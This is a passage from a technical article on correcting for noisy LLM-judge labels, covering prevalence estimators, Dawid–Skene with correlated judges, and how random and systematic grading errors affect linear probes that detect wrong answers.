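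Even the best method saves a limited amount of checking. In the running example, PPI++ makes an estimate from 200 gold labels as precise as one from about 310 gold labels alone, and unlimited graded answers would raise this only to about 350. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, cites a more general limit that Dorner and colleagues proved in 2025. If the judge is no more capable than the model it judges, no such correction can cut the number of gold labels needed by more than half.

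### Carrying the rates over to another model

PPI++ needs a gold sample with the same share of wrong answers as the large set, but Rogan–Gladen needs only the grader's error rates, m and f, to be the same in both. With Rogan–Gladen, a laboratory could in principle measure these rates once and reuse them for every new model. Lee and colleagues confirmed in simulations that Rogan–Gladen stays unbiased when the share of wrong answers changes but the grader's behaviour doesn't.

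A grader's error rates often depend on the model it is grading. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that graders without a reference answer overrate models weaker than themselves, because they accept a wrong answer whenever they would have given the same one. The miss rate therefore depends on how many mistakes the grader and the model share.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models' scores with the same error rates can make a comparison less accurate than leaving them uncorrected. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro test, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much better at grading Qwen, with 1 − m − f at 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error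 rates put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with an interval from 19.4 to 49.3. PPI++ with separate gold labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated the gap at 14.9 points. On mathematics questions, the judge's grading quality differed less between the two models, but the shared correction still produced a clear gap where there was almost none.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had to apply a grader's error rates to a kind of item on which they had not been measured. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. In a checked sample, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers then repeated the whole calculation 10,000 times, each time redrawing the papers and both error rates at random, and took the middle 95% of the results as their interval. This interval includes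 the uncertainty in the error rates without needing a variance formula. It doesn't account for the possibility that the rates differ when both comments come from human reviewers, because the checked sample contained no such pairs. The researchers call the assumption that the rates are the same plausible but untested.

### Several graders and no gold labels

If several graders mark the same answers, we can use their disagreements to help estimate their error rates. Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They had patient records in mind, where doctors disagree and nobody knows the truth. Their model gives each grader k its own error rates, m_k and f_k, and assumes that graders make mistakes independently of one another, given whether the answer is right or wrong.

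The algorithm, called expectation-maximisation, alternates between estimating the truth and estimating the error rates:

1. Give each answer a starting probability q of being wrong, such as the share of graders who marked it wrong.
2. Treat the q values as fractional labels. Set π to their average. Set m_k to the sum of q over the answers grader k marked right, divided by the sum of q over all answers. Set f_k to the sum of 1 − q over the answers it marked wrong, divided by the sum of 1 − q over all answers.
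3. Recalculate each q from the new rates by Bayes' rule: q = πA/(πA + (1 − π)B). A multiplies together 1 − m_k for each grader who marked the answer wrong and m_k for each who marked it right. B does the same with f_k and 1 − f_k.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose three graders all have m = 0.10 and f = 0.20, and π = 0.30. Two of them mark an answer wrong and one marks it right. Then πA = 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0243 and (1 − π)B = 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0224, so q = 0.52. A majority vote would label the answer wrong, even though the probability that it is wrong is only slightly above one half. *SkillAggregation* (2024) gives the same algorithm for language model judges but omits the factor π, which is equivalent to assuming that half the answers are wrong and would give q = 0.72 here. *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, a manual page for the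 statistics program Stan, keeps the factor.

Each round fits the labels at least as well as the one before, but the algorithm can settle on a solution that isn't the best. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) notes that this makes the quality of the result hard to guarantee.

Sometimes the labels don't determine the error rates at all. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, compared the number of unknowns with the number of independent facts in the data. Two graders marking one set of answers produce four counts (both wrong, both right, and two kinds of disagreement), which amount to three independent shares. There are five unknowns: π and two error rates per grader. Many different combinations therefore fit the labels equally well. A second set of answers adds three shares and only one unknown, its own π, which makes six of each. The rates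 are then identifiable if:

- the two sets have different shares of wrong answers;
- each grader has the same m and f in both sets;
- the graders' mistakes are independent, given whether the answer is right or wrong.

With three graders, a single set is enough, because their labels give seven independent shares for seven unknowns. But the equations always have a second solution, with right and wrong swapped. In the running example, a grader with m = 0.80 and f = 0.90 marking a set in which 70% of answers are wrong would produce the same labels. Researchers rule out this second solution by assuming that the graders do better than chance, so that m + f is below 1.

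Hui and Walter tried their method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using data from 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium. The estimated miss rates were 3.4% and 3.1%. Among 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by laboratory culture, the rates were 3.0% and 3.3%. For language models, the two groups could be answers from a weak model and a strong one, but Fiedler's results suggest that a judge's error rates would often differ between them.

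Labels from only two graders on one set of examples are not enough to estimate the graders' error rates, so the method needs additional information. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) ran Dawid–Skene on the labels of two language models, using starting values from 400 human labels and a prior that favors accurate graders. The estimates then depend heavily on the starting values and the prior.

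### Graders that share mistakes

Language model graders are more likely to violate the independence assumption than any other, because they are trained on similar text and use the same references. The algorithm treats agreement as a sign of accuracy, so it overestimates the accuracy of graders that make the same mistakes.

Suppose three graders each have m = 0.10 and f = 0.20, and 30% of the answers are wrong. Grader C makes its mistakes independently. Grader B copies grader A's label on a random half of the answers in one case and on all of them in the other. The table shows the error rates that Dawid–Skene would estimate in each case with an unlimited number of answers.

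| | Truth | B copies half | B copies all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate of A and B | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0 |
| False-alarm rate of A and B | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Miss rate of C | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| False-alarm rate of C | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Share of answers wrong | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

When B copies everything, the algorithm treats A's labels as the truth, and C looks like the worst of the three although it is the only one that adds information. The data can't reveal this error because, with three graders, the model has as many unknowns as there are facts, so it fits perfectly in all three columns. A fourth grader would provide extra facts for testing the model, but wouldn't help if all four shared the same mistakes.

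Kohli measured how strongly the errors of real judges are correlated. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided whether one sentence follows from another on 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. The average correlation φ between two judges' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, k/(1 + (k − 1)φ), these k = 9 judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%, while independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Dawid–Skene and weighted voting recovered at most 11% of the shortfall from independent judges' accuracy on any dataset.

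The judges' errors may overlap less in ordinary grading. Two-thirds of Kohli's items came from the middle and upper ranges of human disagreement, and on some of these the judges' shared "mistake" may be a reasonable reading that most annotators rejected. But the effective number of judges was also about two when they chose the better of two answers, a task on which they were much more accurate.

### The probe's own predictions

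It is also possible to estimate m and f with a single grader and no gold labels, by using a probe trained on the noisy labels. Such a probe estimates the chance that the grader will mark an answer wrong. Under random noise, for an answer with activation x, this chance is

P(ỹ = 1 | x) = (1 − m)·P(y = 1 | x) + f·P(y = 0 | x).

The right-hand side equals 1 − m for an answer that is certain to be wrong and f for one that is certain to be right. Such answers are called anchor points. To use them, one trains the probe and takes its highest prediction on held-out answers as 1 − m and its lowest as f. In the running example, a perfect probe's predictions would range from 0.20 to 0.90.

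This method fails if no answer is certain to be right or wrong. If the most obviously wrong answer has a 90% chance of being wrong, a perfect probe gives it 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83, so the estimate of m is 0.17 instead of 0.10. The method also relies on the one or two most extreme predictions. An overconfident probe can push those close to 0 and 1, which makes the grader look almost perfect.

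*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) uses all the confident predictions instead of only the most extreme ones. It splits the data into four parts and predicts label probabilities for the answers in each part with a classifier trained on the other three. The threshold for "wrong" is the average predicted probability of "wrong" among the answers labelled wrong, and the threshold for "right" is set the same way. An answer counts as truly wrong if its probability of "wrong" reaches the "wrong" threshold, and as truly right if its probability of "right" reaches the "right" threshold. If it reaches both, it gets the label with the larger probability, and if it reaches neither, it isn't counted.

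Here are ten answers, four of which the grader labelled wrong:

| Grader's label | Predicted probability of "wrong" | Threshold for its own label |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Right | 0.70, 0.45, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.70 |

An answer counts as wrong if its number is at least 0.65. It counts as right if its probability of "right" is at least 0.70, so its number must be 0.30 or less. The answer at 0.45 drops out. The resulting counts are the confident joint:

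| | Counted as wrong | Counted as right |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled wrong | 3 | 1 |
| Labelled right | 1 | 4 |

The second row adds up to 5, but the grader labelled six answers as right, so the method scales its entries up to 1.2 and 4.8. The estimated number of wrong answers is 3 + 1.2 = 4.2. The miss rate is 1.2/4.2, or 0.29, and the false-alarm rate is 1/5.8, or 0.17. Northcutt and colleagues mainly use these counts to find and remove suspect examples before training.

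Confident learning provably finds exactly the label errors if the noise is random and the classifier's predictions are close enough to ideal. With two classes, they are close enough if every wrong answer scores above one threshold and every right answer scores below a second, lower one. This is realistic for some image datasets but not for error-detecting probes, because a probe that met the condition would have an AUROC of 1. With weaker probes, the method counts the probe's errors as the grader's. Suppose every label is correct, half the answers are wrong, and the probe's scores for right and wrong answers follow two equally wide bell curves that overlap enough to give an AUROC of 0.76, about what linear probes reach on trivia. Even if the predicted probabilities are well calibrated, confident learning would estimate both m and f at about 0.25, although both are zero.

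### Habits the probe has learned

Systematic noise causes the opposite problem. Suppose the earlier grader, which rejects 40% of long right answers and no short right ones, also accepts a random 10% of wrong answers. A probe can easily read an answer's length from the activations. If it learned the grader's behaviour perfectly, it would predict a rejection probability of 0.9 for wrong answers, 0.4 for long right answers and 0 for short right ones.

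The threshold for "wrong" is then 0.73 and the threshold for "right" is 0.81. Long right answers have a 0.4 probability of "wrong" and 0.6 of "right", so they reach neither threshold and are not counted. All 140 false alarms are long right answers, so the confident joint contains no right answer labelled wrong, and the estimate of f is 0 instead of 0.20. If the same number of false alarms had been spread at random, an equally good probe would have recovered f exactly.

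If the grader rejected every long answer, the probe would predict "wrong" for all of them, and its predictions would agree with the labels. Leaving out part of the data in training wouldn't help, because the grader makes the same error in every part. The activations and the noisy labels would look the same if long answers really were wrong more often, so no calculation on those two alone can distinguish the cases.

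A gold sample of 200 answers can show that the grader's error rate depends on answer length, but only if the researcher thinks to split the sample by length. Of the 140 right answers in the sample, about 70 would be long and 70 short, and the grader would have rejected about 28 of the long ones and none of the short ones. Edwards and colleagues recommend estimating separate error rates for each group when the rates differ like this.

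## What random grading errors do to a probe

If a grader's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is right or wrong, a probe trained on enough of the grader's labels can rank answers as well as one trained on true labels. The mistakes still distort the probe's probabilities, move its cut-off and increase the number of answers needed to train it. They also affect some fitting methods more than others.

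### The probabilities a probe learns

Write η(x) for the true chance that an answer with activation x is wrong. The formula given earlier for the chance q(x) that the grader marks it wrong then simplifies to

q(x) = f + (1 − m − f)·η(x).

A probe fitted to the grader's labels estimates q instead of η. In the running example, with m = 0.10 and f = 0.20, q is 0.20 + 0.70η:

| True chance that the answer is wrong (η) | Chance that the grader marks it wrong (q) |
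|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.30 | 0.41 |
| 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.90 |

When m + f is below 1, q increases with η. A probe that estimated q perfectly would then rank the answers in the same order as one that estimated η perfectly, so the two would have the same AUROC on true labels. If m + f is above 1, the order reverses.

Random grading errors squeeze the probe's probabilities into a narrower range. Anyone who knows m and f can undo this with η = (q − f)/(1 − m − f), but dividing by 0.70 also multiplies the probe's estimation errors by 1.43.

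A cut-off of 0.5 on q corresponds to a true chance of error of (0.5 − f)/(1 − m − f), which is 0.43 here, so the probe flags some answers that are more likely right than wrong. A cut-off of (1 − m + f)/2, or 0.55 here, flags only answers that are more likely wrong than right. This cut-off equals 0.5 when m and f are equal.

A threshold of 0.5 is useless when the grader is very one-sided. If f is above 0.5, q is above 0.5 for every answer, so the probe flags everything. ROUGE-L came close to this on Mistral's full-sentence answers, where it rejected at least four in five of the answers the GPT-4o mini judge accepted. If those rejections had been random, a probe trained on them could still have had a good AUROC, and a researcher who looked only at AUROC wouldn't have noticed the problem.

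### Goals that don't depend on the error rates

Finding the probe with the best AUROC or balanced error doesn't require knowing m or f. Balanced error is the average of the probe's own miss rate and false-alarm rate. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) shows that each measure's value on noisy labels is a rising straight-line function of its value on true labels. Grading errors therefore change the value, but the probe that does best on unlimited noisy labels also does best on true ones.

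The cut-off on η that minimizes balanced error is the share of wrong answers, 0.30. The best cut-off on q is the share of answers labelled wrong, 0.41, which anyone can calculate from the labels. Both cut-offs flag the same answers, as the table above shows.

Menon and colleagues also prove that balanced error is essentially the only goal of this kind for which the cut-off never depends on the unknown error rates. For example, a company that considers a missed error four times as bad as a false alarm should flag every answer with a true chance of error above 0.20. This corresponds to a cut-off of 0.34 on q, which the company can calculate only if it knows both m and f.

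These results assume a model flexible enough to represent q. A linear probe may not be, so its direction needs a separate check.

### The difference-of-means probe

Random errors leave the direction of a difference-of-means probe unchanged. The right answers that the grader rejects are a random sample of all right answers, so their average activation is μ(right), apart from sampling error. For the same reason, the wrong answers it accepts average μ(wrong). The two groups that the grader creates therefore have these means:

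- labelled wrong: PPV·μ(wrong) + (1 − PPV)·μ(right);
- labelled right: (1 − NPV)·μ(wrong) + NPV·μ(right).

Subtracting the second from the first gives

(PPV + NPV − 1)·(μ(wrong) − μ(right)).

This is the original direction multiplied by a number, which in the running example is 0.659 + 0.949 − 1 = 0.61. Multiplying all scores by a positive number doesn't change their order, so the AUROC on true labels stays the same.

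The cut-off can still move. Suppose wrong answers average 2 along some direction and right answers average 0. The halfway point, a common choice of cut-off, is 1. With the grader's labels, the two averages become 1.32 and 0.10, which lowers the halfway point to 0.71, so the probe flags more answers as wrong.

The same grader weakens the signal more when errors are rare. If only 10% of answers are wrong, PPV is 0.333 and NPV is 0.986, and the difference shrinks to 0.32 of its true size.

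### The cost in training data

This shrinkage matters only when the number of answers is limited, because the random error in the two averages stays about as large while the difference between them gets smaller. *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019), a paper on training text classifiers from keywords, derives a bound on the loss of AUROC that grows with 1/(PPV + NPV − 1). Such bounds usually shrink with the square root of the number of examples, so keeping the same guarantee takes about 2.7 times as many answers (1/0.61²).

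For the difference of means, a direct calculation gives a slightly lower cost. The required number of answers grows by

s(1 − s) / [π(1 − π)(1 − m − f)²],

where π is the share of wrong answers and s the share labelled wrong. This is 2.4 in the running example. It is below 2.7 because the grader's labels split the answers more evenly than the true ones, which makes the difference between the averages more precise. If 10% of answers are wrong, the factor is 4.5.

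The next table shows what this does to a probe's AUROC on true labels, assuming that the activations form two round Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions and that the best possible probe would reach 0.85.

| Training answers | 30% wrong, true labels | 30% wrong, grader's labels | 10% wrong, true labels | 10% wrong, grader's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
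| 10,000 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the exact numbers will differ. But random grading errors will generally harm a probe most when it is trained on few answers and few of those answers are wrong.

With small training sets, logistic regression can also memorise the false labels. Without a penalty on large weights, a probe with 4,096 weights and a bias will almost always fit any labelling of up to 4,097 answers perfectly.

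### When logistic regression keeps its direction

Even with unlimited data, logistic regression may learn a different direction. It models the chance of a "wrong" label as an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 with the score. With the grader's labels, the curve runs from 0.20 to 0.90, and no choice of weights reproduces it.

Often this does no harm. Li and Duan (1989), in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, studied models that assume the wrong curve. They proved that the fitted direction still converges to the true one, apart from its length, under three conditions:

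- the loss is convex in the score, as it is for logistic regression;
- the average loss has a proper minimum;
- among answers with the same true score, the average of any other combination of features is a linear function of that score.

The last condition holds if the activations are Gaussian or, more generally, elliptical, meaning that their density is constant on nested ellipsoids. It also holds for two Gaussian clouds with the same shape and different centres, the textbook model of right and wrong answers, although the two clouds together aren't elliptical.

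If the activations lie along a curve instead, logistic regression can reduce its loss by giving weight to features unrelated to correctness. Duan and Li (1991), in *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression*, show that least squares can also miss the true direction in that case, and they bound how far off it can be.

But random label errors don't make least squares any worse. The expected label of an answer is f + (1 − m − f)y, where y is its true label, so the covariance between the label and each feature is multiplied by 1 − m − f, which is 0.70 here. The activations don't change, so all the fitted weights are also multiplied by 0.70 and their direction stays the same. van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) show this for m = f in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, and the argument also covers unequal rates if the probe has a bias term.

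### How random errors can defeat logistic regression

*Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2010) describes a tiny dataset on which random label errors make a large family of methods, including logistic regression, fail. The version below has four answers, all wrong, each with an activation of two numbers. A positive score means "wrong".

| Name of the example | Activation | Score after training with 10% of labels flipped |
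|---|---|---|
| Large margin | (1, 0) | 2.92 |
| Penaliser (two copies) | (0.05, −0.05) | −0.03 |
| Puller | (0.05, 0.25) | 1.03 |

The direction (1, 0) gives all four answers a positive score. But when 10% of the labels are flipped at random, logistic regression without a bias term learns weights of about (2.92, 3.54) and misclassifies both penalisers.

This happens because a large score adds a large loss when the label is flipped. To give the penalisers a score of 2 using only the first feature, the first weight would have to be 40. The large-margin answer would then also score 40, and each flipped copy of it would add about 40 to the loss. So the first weight stays near 3, and the fit raises the second weight instead. This raises the puller's score five times as fast as it lowers each penaliser's, and the penalisers' scores end up below zero.

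Long and Servedio prove that for any flip rate between 0 and 0.5 and any loss in their family, some spacing of the points leads to the same 50% error. Neither stopping training early nor penalizing the sum of the absolute weights prevents this.

van Rooyen and colleagues point out that a bias term would solve the example as stated, because it can label everything "wrong". But it is easy to repair. If we add four right answers at the mirror-image positions, such as (−1, 0), symmetry keeps the best bias at zero and logistic regression misclassifies half of each class. Its AUROC is then 0.75, although a perfect linear probe exists.

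Given enough data, the difference of means classifies all eight answers correctly at any flip rate below 50%. Van Rooyen and colleagues tested essentially this classifier on samples of 800 from the original example. With 40% of labels flipped, their classifier made no errors, while a support vector machine, another standard linear classifier, averaged 42% errors.

They also prove that a strong penalty on the squared weights pushes logistic regression towards the difference of means. The penalty keeps all scores close to zero, where the loss is almost a straight line, so an example with a flipped label can no longer get a large score and dominate the fit.

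### The price of robustness

A method can be unaffected by random grading errors and still perform badly. *The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) gives an example where the mean-based direction has a 50% error rate even though the labels are correct and there is a clear gap between the classes. A few outliers pull the average towards themselves, which puts half of the data on the wrong side. Random errors don't make this worse because the result is already as bad as guessing.

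Ordinary datasets show a milder version of the same trade-off. On measurements of iris flowers with 40% of labels flipped, the mean-based classifier of van Rooyen and colleagues had an error rate of 13%, against 35% for the support vector machine. On another of their datasets, the mean-based classifier had an error rate of 19% with true labels, against 5% for the support vector machine. It did better than the support vector machine on that dataset only once 20% of the labels were flipped, which raised the support vector machine's error rate to 21%.

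Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023) argue in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* that linear models cause the failure, not convex losses. A more flexible model could represent q directly and would then rank answers correctly. But it would also need more labels and could memorise more of the false ones, which makes it a poor choice for a probe trained on a few thousand answers.

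### How well real activations fit the theory

The theory is most reassuring if right and wrong answers form two clouds of the same shape. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, tested whether they do on three datasets, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average AUROC of several linear probes and what is known about how random errors affect their direction.

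| Probe | AUROC | Direction with unlimited noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.834 | Unchanged |
| Linear discriminant analysis with shrinkage | 0.920 | Nearly unchanged |
| Logistic regression with a squared-weight penalty | 0.952 | Unchanged if the activations meet Li and Duan's conditions |

Linear discriminant analysis adjusts the difference of means for correlations between features. Without shrinkage, it gives the same direction as least squares. Shrinkage makes the estimate more stable when there are thousands of features. A researcher worried about random errors could choose linear discriminant analysis over logistic regression and lose about 0.03 AUROC on clean data.

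Logistic regression is probably fairly safe here too. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the two clouds had nearly the same spread, with a correlation of at least 0.96 between their 20 largest variances for each model. A small neural network came within 0.002 of logistic regression on every dataset, so there was little extra signal for a more flexible probe to find. Statistical tests rejected an exact Gaussian shape, but the departures were moderate, with absolute skewness of at most 0.55.

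Lee, Seo and Lim put more weight on the fall in AUROC to 0.499 when they removed the mean difference from the activations. They take this as proof that the direction of that difference is necessary. But this drop is almost guaranteed for a linear probe, because once both groups have the same mean, the best weights for logistic regression are all zero, whatever else distinguishes the groups.

A bigger limitation is that the datasets supplied both the right and the wrong answers. In a small test on 817 answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote itself, the mean difference computed from the supplied answers had an AUROC of 0.477, slightly worse than guessing. The model's own answers may have a mean difference in another direction, but the study doesn't show whether their clouds have the same shape. The case for logistic regression is therefore weaker for probes trained on the model's own answers,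 the kind most researchers now use.

### Flipping labels on purpose

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran the broadest experiment on how random label errors affect probes. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks for Gemma-2-9B. A few are about whether an answer to a question is true, but most are about other things, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. They trained each probe on up to 1,024 examples, flipping between 0 and 50% of the training labels in steps of five percentage points, and left the test labels clean.

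They compared ordinary logistic regression with a probe on the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set, many of which have a recognisable meaning. The probe used the 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes. Logistic regression did better on average, although the researchers had hoped that meaningful features would make false labels harder to learn. The autoencoder probe did better on some datasets, and results with Llama-3.1-8B were similar.

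The formulas above suggest how severe these conditions were. With balanced classes and a share r of labels flipped, the mean difference shrinks by 1 − 2r and the required number of examples grows by 1/(1 − 2r)². For a difference-of-means probe, 1,024 labels are then worth the following number of true labels:

| Labels flipped | Equivalent number of true labels |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1,024 |
| 10% | 655 |
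| 20% | 369 |
| 30% | 164 |
| 40% | 41 |
| 50% | 0 |

Flipping 10% of the labels has the same effect as losing more than a third of the training data, and flipping 40% has the same effect as losing 96% of it. The flips were equally likely in both directions, whereas most graders make one kind of mistake more often than the other.

In their other experiments, Kantamneni and colleagues chose between types of probe by AUROC on a validation set, a part of the training data held back for such decisions. They did not do this when labels were flipped, because the choice would have been arbitrary. Noisy AUROC favours the best probe when data is unlimited, but with 1,024 examples, the validation set has only about 205. Suppose two probes have true AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.83. Flipping 30% of the labels shrinks the expected gap from 0.02 to 0.008 and raises the standard error of each measurement from about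 0.03 to 0.04. A much larger validation set would make the choice reliable again.

One of the 113 datasets already contained many doubtful labels. CoLA is a dataset of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical, and "An example of these substances be tobacco" is labeled grammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 of its sentences, and the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. A logistic regression probe trained on the original labels matched the majority verdicts only about as often as those labels did. If the errors had been random, training could have averaged them out and made the probe more accurate than its labels. The probe also did poorly on the sentences whose labels the judges rejected, while a classifier using a single autoencoder feature did considerably better on them. The probe had therefore probably learned some of the pattern in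 the errors, although the task may be too hard for a linear probe, or the three judges may share mistakes.

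## What systematic grading errors do to a probe

When a grader's mistakes follow a pattern that is detectable in the activations, the probe learns that pattern along with the difference between right and wrong answers. A larger training set averages out random errors but not systematic ones. The probe trained on CoLA's doubtful grammar labels probably learned such a pattern.

### Error rates that vary between answers

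Write m(x) and f(x) for the grader's miss rate and false-alarm rate on answers with activation x. The chance that the grader marks such an answer wrong is then

q(x) = f(x) + (1 − m(x) − f(x))·η(x).

Let q be the chance that the grader marks an answer wrong, and η the true chance that it is wrong. If the grader's error rates are the same for every answer, q depends only on η, so ranking answers by q gives the same order as ranking them by η. If the error rates vary, two answers that are equally likely to be wrong can have different values of q. Giving them different scores then lowers the training loss, so the probe learns to predict the grader's verdicts, including its systematic errors.

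A probe can learn a grader's systematic errors only if the activations contain information about when those errors occur. Suppose a grader rejects correct answers whenever the reference answer contains a typo. The reference is not part of the model's input, so the activations contain little information about where the typos are, and these rejections act much like random noise. Errors that depend on length or topic are more dangerous because a probe can usually decode both from the activations.

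### A grader that rejects long answers

In a milder version of the length habit described earlier, half of all answers are long, and 30% of the answers of each length are wrong, so length is unrelated to correctness. The grader misses 10% of the wrong answers at either length. It rejects 5% of the short correct answers and 35% of the long ones, which keeps the average false-alarm rate at 20%.

| | Short answers | Long answers |
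|---|---|---|
| Wrong and labelled wrong | 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.270 | 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.270 |
| Right but labelled wrong | 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035 | 0.70 × 0.35 = 0.245 |
| All labelled wrong | 0.305 | 0.515 |

The overall share of answers labelled wrong is still 0.41, and m, f, PPV and NPV are the same as in the running example. But a long answer with a 30% chance of being wrong now has the same q as a short answer with a 55% chance. A probe that estimated q perfectly and used a cut-off of 0.5 would flag long answers when their true chance of error was above 27%, but short answers only when it was above 53%.

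The difference-of-means probe picks up the habit through the make-up of its two groups. Long answers are 63% of those labelled wrong and 41% of those labelled right. If length and correctness each shift the activations by a fixed amount, the probe's direction becomes

0.61·(μ(wrong) − μ(right)) + 0.22·(μ(long) − μ(short)).

The first term is the shrunken direction that random errors would also give. The second would be zero if the errors were random.

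The effect of the second term depends on how far length shifts the activations. The table gives the probe's AUROC, measured against true labels, with unlimited training data. These values assume that the activations for each combination of length and correctness follow a spherical Gaussian distribution, that length and correctness shift the activations in perpendicular directions, and that a probe trained on true labels would reach an AUROC of 0.85.

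| Shift from length, compared with shift from correctness | Difference of means | Least squares |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Equal | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Twice as large | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Three times as large | 0.64 | 0.81 |

The damage comes mostly from comparing answers of different lengths. In the third row, the difference-of-means probe scores a wrong short answer above a right long one only 36% of the time. Least squares is less affected because it gives less weight to directions along which the answers vary a lot, and a large length shift creates such a direction. Its AUROC levels off at about 0.80 however large the shift becomes. The difference of means doesn't make this correction, so it can be a poor choice when errors are systematic, even though it is safe against random ones.

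A grader's habits would influence a probe more when the truth signal is weaker. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements with typing errors, unusual word order and translation. Probes became worse at separating true from false as the wording moved further from the model's typical training text. A probe may therefore rely most on the grader's habits when the text is unfamiliar to the model.

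### Why more data does not help

In a sample of 200 answers, the gap between the shares of long and short answers labelled wrong would be 0.21, plus or minus 0.13. With 10,000 answers, the margin of error would shrink to 0.02, but the gap would still be 0.21. More answers from the same grader therefore only make the length component more precise. If the errors were random, the estimated gap would instead shrink towards zero as the sample grew.

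Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, turn this into a general limit. For two classes, they define the relative signal strength of the noisy labels at x as

(q(x) − ½) / (η(x) − ½),

or zero if this is negative. It is zero wherever the grader's more likely verdict differs from the truth's. In the length example, this happens for long answers with a true chance of error between 27% and 50%, and for short ones between 50% and 53%.

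Suppose the signal strength exceeds some value κ for all but a share ε of the answers. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method trained only on noisy labels can guarantee an error rate closer to the best possible one than

ε/2 + a term proportional to 1/(κ√n),

where n is the number of training examples. More data shrinks only the second term. If the grader's habits reversed the best verdict on 10% of the answers, the guarantee could never be better than five percentage points above the best error rate. This is a worst-case result, so a particular probe may do better, but nothing in the noisy labels would show that it had.

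They also prove that training on the labels as if they were correct comes close to this limit. To do much better, a method needs some extra assumption or information. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) likewise derives a minimum error proportional to the noise level, and gives this as a reason to collect some clean labels.

Some systematic errors are harmless for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose the grader mislabels right and wrong answers with the same probability r(x), which is always below one half. If η is the probability that an answer is correct and q is the probability that the grader marks it correct, then q − ½ = (1 − 2r)(η − ½). Since q − ½ and η − ½ have the same sign, the best verdict at a cut-off of 0.5 stays the same for every answer. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) shows that a sufficiently flexible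 classifier then has the same optimum on noisy and true labels.

The ranking of answers can still change. Suppose a grader flips 40% of the labels on long answers and none on short ones. A long answer with a 90% chance of being wrong then has a 58% chance of being labeled wrong (q = 0.58). A short answer with a 60% chance of being wrong has q = 0.60, so it ranks above the long one. A probe could therefore make the best possible decisions at one threshold and still have a lower AUROC.

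### Mistakes that the judge and the model share

A language model judge can also share the answering model's false beliefs, which are harder to spot than a habit of grading by length. Suppose all 30 misses in the running example are answers that the judge would also have given. The average miss rate is still 0.10, but m is 1 for these 30 answers and 0 for the other 270 wrong answers. If the false alarms are random, a right answer has a 0.20 chance of being labeled "wrong", while a shared mistake has no chance.

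A probe that reproduced these chances perfectly would rate the 30 shared mistakes as less likely to be wrong than any right answer. Its AUROC would be 0.90, compared with 1.00 if the grader had missed the same number of mistakes at random.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures how often models make the same mistake. On one set of four-option questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On another set with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice. More accurate models had more similar errors, even after the researchers allowed for shared developers, architectures and sizes.

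These figures give a rough idea of the miss rate of a judge that has no reference answer. Suppose the judge gets half of the model's failed questions wrong, and when it does, its answer matches the model's 60% of the time. It would accept about 30% of the model's wrong answers. Free-form answers probably match less often, because they aren't limited to a few tempting options.

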